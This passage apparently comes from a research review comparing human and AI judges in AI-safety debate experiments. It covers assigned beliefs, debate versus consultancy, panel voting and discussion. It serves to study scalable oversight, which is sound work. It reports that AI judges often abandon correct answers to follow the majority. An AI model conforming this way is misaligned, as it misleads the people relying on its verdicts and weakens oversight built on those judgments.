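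The prompt made this more likely. Judges were instructed to respond authentically from the assigned perspective and not to rely on general knowledge, but they could change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have treated these instructions as contradictory and that some results may reflect how they resolved the conflict.

Beliefs assigned to AI judges also seem to be much firmer than people's own beliefs. The AI judges' first answers matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, while people's first answers matched their own general beliefs 67% of the time. Before debate, Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 83 out of 100 when it held a false belief, compared with 61 for people with false beliefs in the main debate group. People who are unsure about an obscure technology need less persuasion to change their minds.

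The researchers also tried to induce beliefs in the small models by adjusting their internal activity. On its own, this hardly worked for false beliefs in Llama and Qwen, which gave the false answer only about a third of the time. A cleaner test would use questions that models get wrong half the time without being told to.

### Why the AI results differ

The studies reached different conclusions about AI judges partly because they made different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compared accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, and every kind of AI judge was more accurate after debate. Carro and colleagues mainly compared accuracy before and after the arguments. In their study, Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief was 78.9% accurate after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, so debate would also have come out slightly ahead by Rahman and colleagues' measure.

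The questions also differed. With no assigned view, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time on the COVID-19 debates and 84.8% of the time on the debates about scientific developments. In the COVID-19 study, the debaters could cite sources that the judges hadn't seen, so even a knowledgeable judge could learn something. In the other study, the commercial judges probably knew most of the facts already.

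The two kinds of prompt also gave the model different tasks. A COVID-19 profile described a person's background and general views and left the model to judge the claim. The belief prompt used by Carro and colleagues gave a general statement that nearly settled the answer. Because half of those statements were false, average accuracy near 50% was almost inevitable. It shouldn't be compared with the 78.5% for judges with profiles.

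Elasky and colleagues explain more specifically when debate helps AI judges. In their version of debate, one model solved a coding or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. They compared this with consultancy, in which a model defended its own solution without a critic. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

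In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same team added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only if the judge has some minimum ability. Gemini 3 Flash was among the judges that benefited, so the small gains in Carro and colleagues' study don't show that AI judges generally can't benefit from debate.

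### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three human judges who had read the same debate and calculated what each group would have decided, though the judges never voted together. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of that gain came from reading the debate. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent errors, their majority will be right 62.8% of the time, so voting adds about four points to a single judge's accuracy. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. People with false general beliefs were still right only 44% of the time after debate, and a majority of three such people would be right about 41% of the time. Replacing some members of a panel that shares a false belief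 would therefore help more than adding similar members.

Discussion after the debate made people more confident but barely changed their accuracy. In rooms of two to four people, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each side, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

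The researchers built panels of AI judges from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned each copy a belief. Panels of three voted correctly 95.5% of the time when most copies had been assigned the true belief and 12.1% of the time when most had been assigned the false one. The vote mainly matched the belief assigned to the majority, so it is weak evidence of how well AI judges would vote if they formed their own views.

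Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates that errors among copies of Qwen3 correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one test of AI judges. At a correlation of 0.95, seven copies are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges (7 / (1 + 6 × 0.95)). Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three different models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

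Discussion can make AI judges follow the majority. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models often gave up correct answers to agree with others. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, so most of the fall may come from deadlock rather than from judges persuading each other of wrong answers.

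Panels of seven different AI judges did better, with accuracy rising from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. Their members were more likely to give the right answer from the start, despite the beliefs they had been told to hold, so following the majority led them to the right answer more often. The panels varied in both models and demographic profiles, so it is impossible to tell which kind of variety helped.
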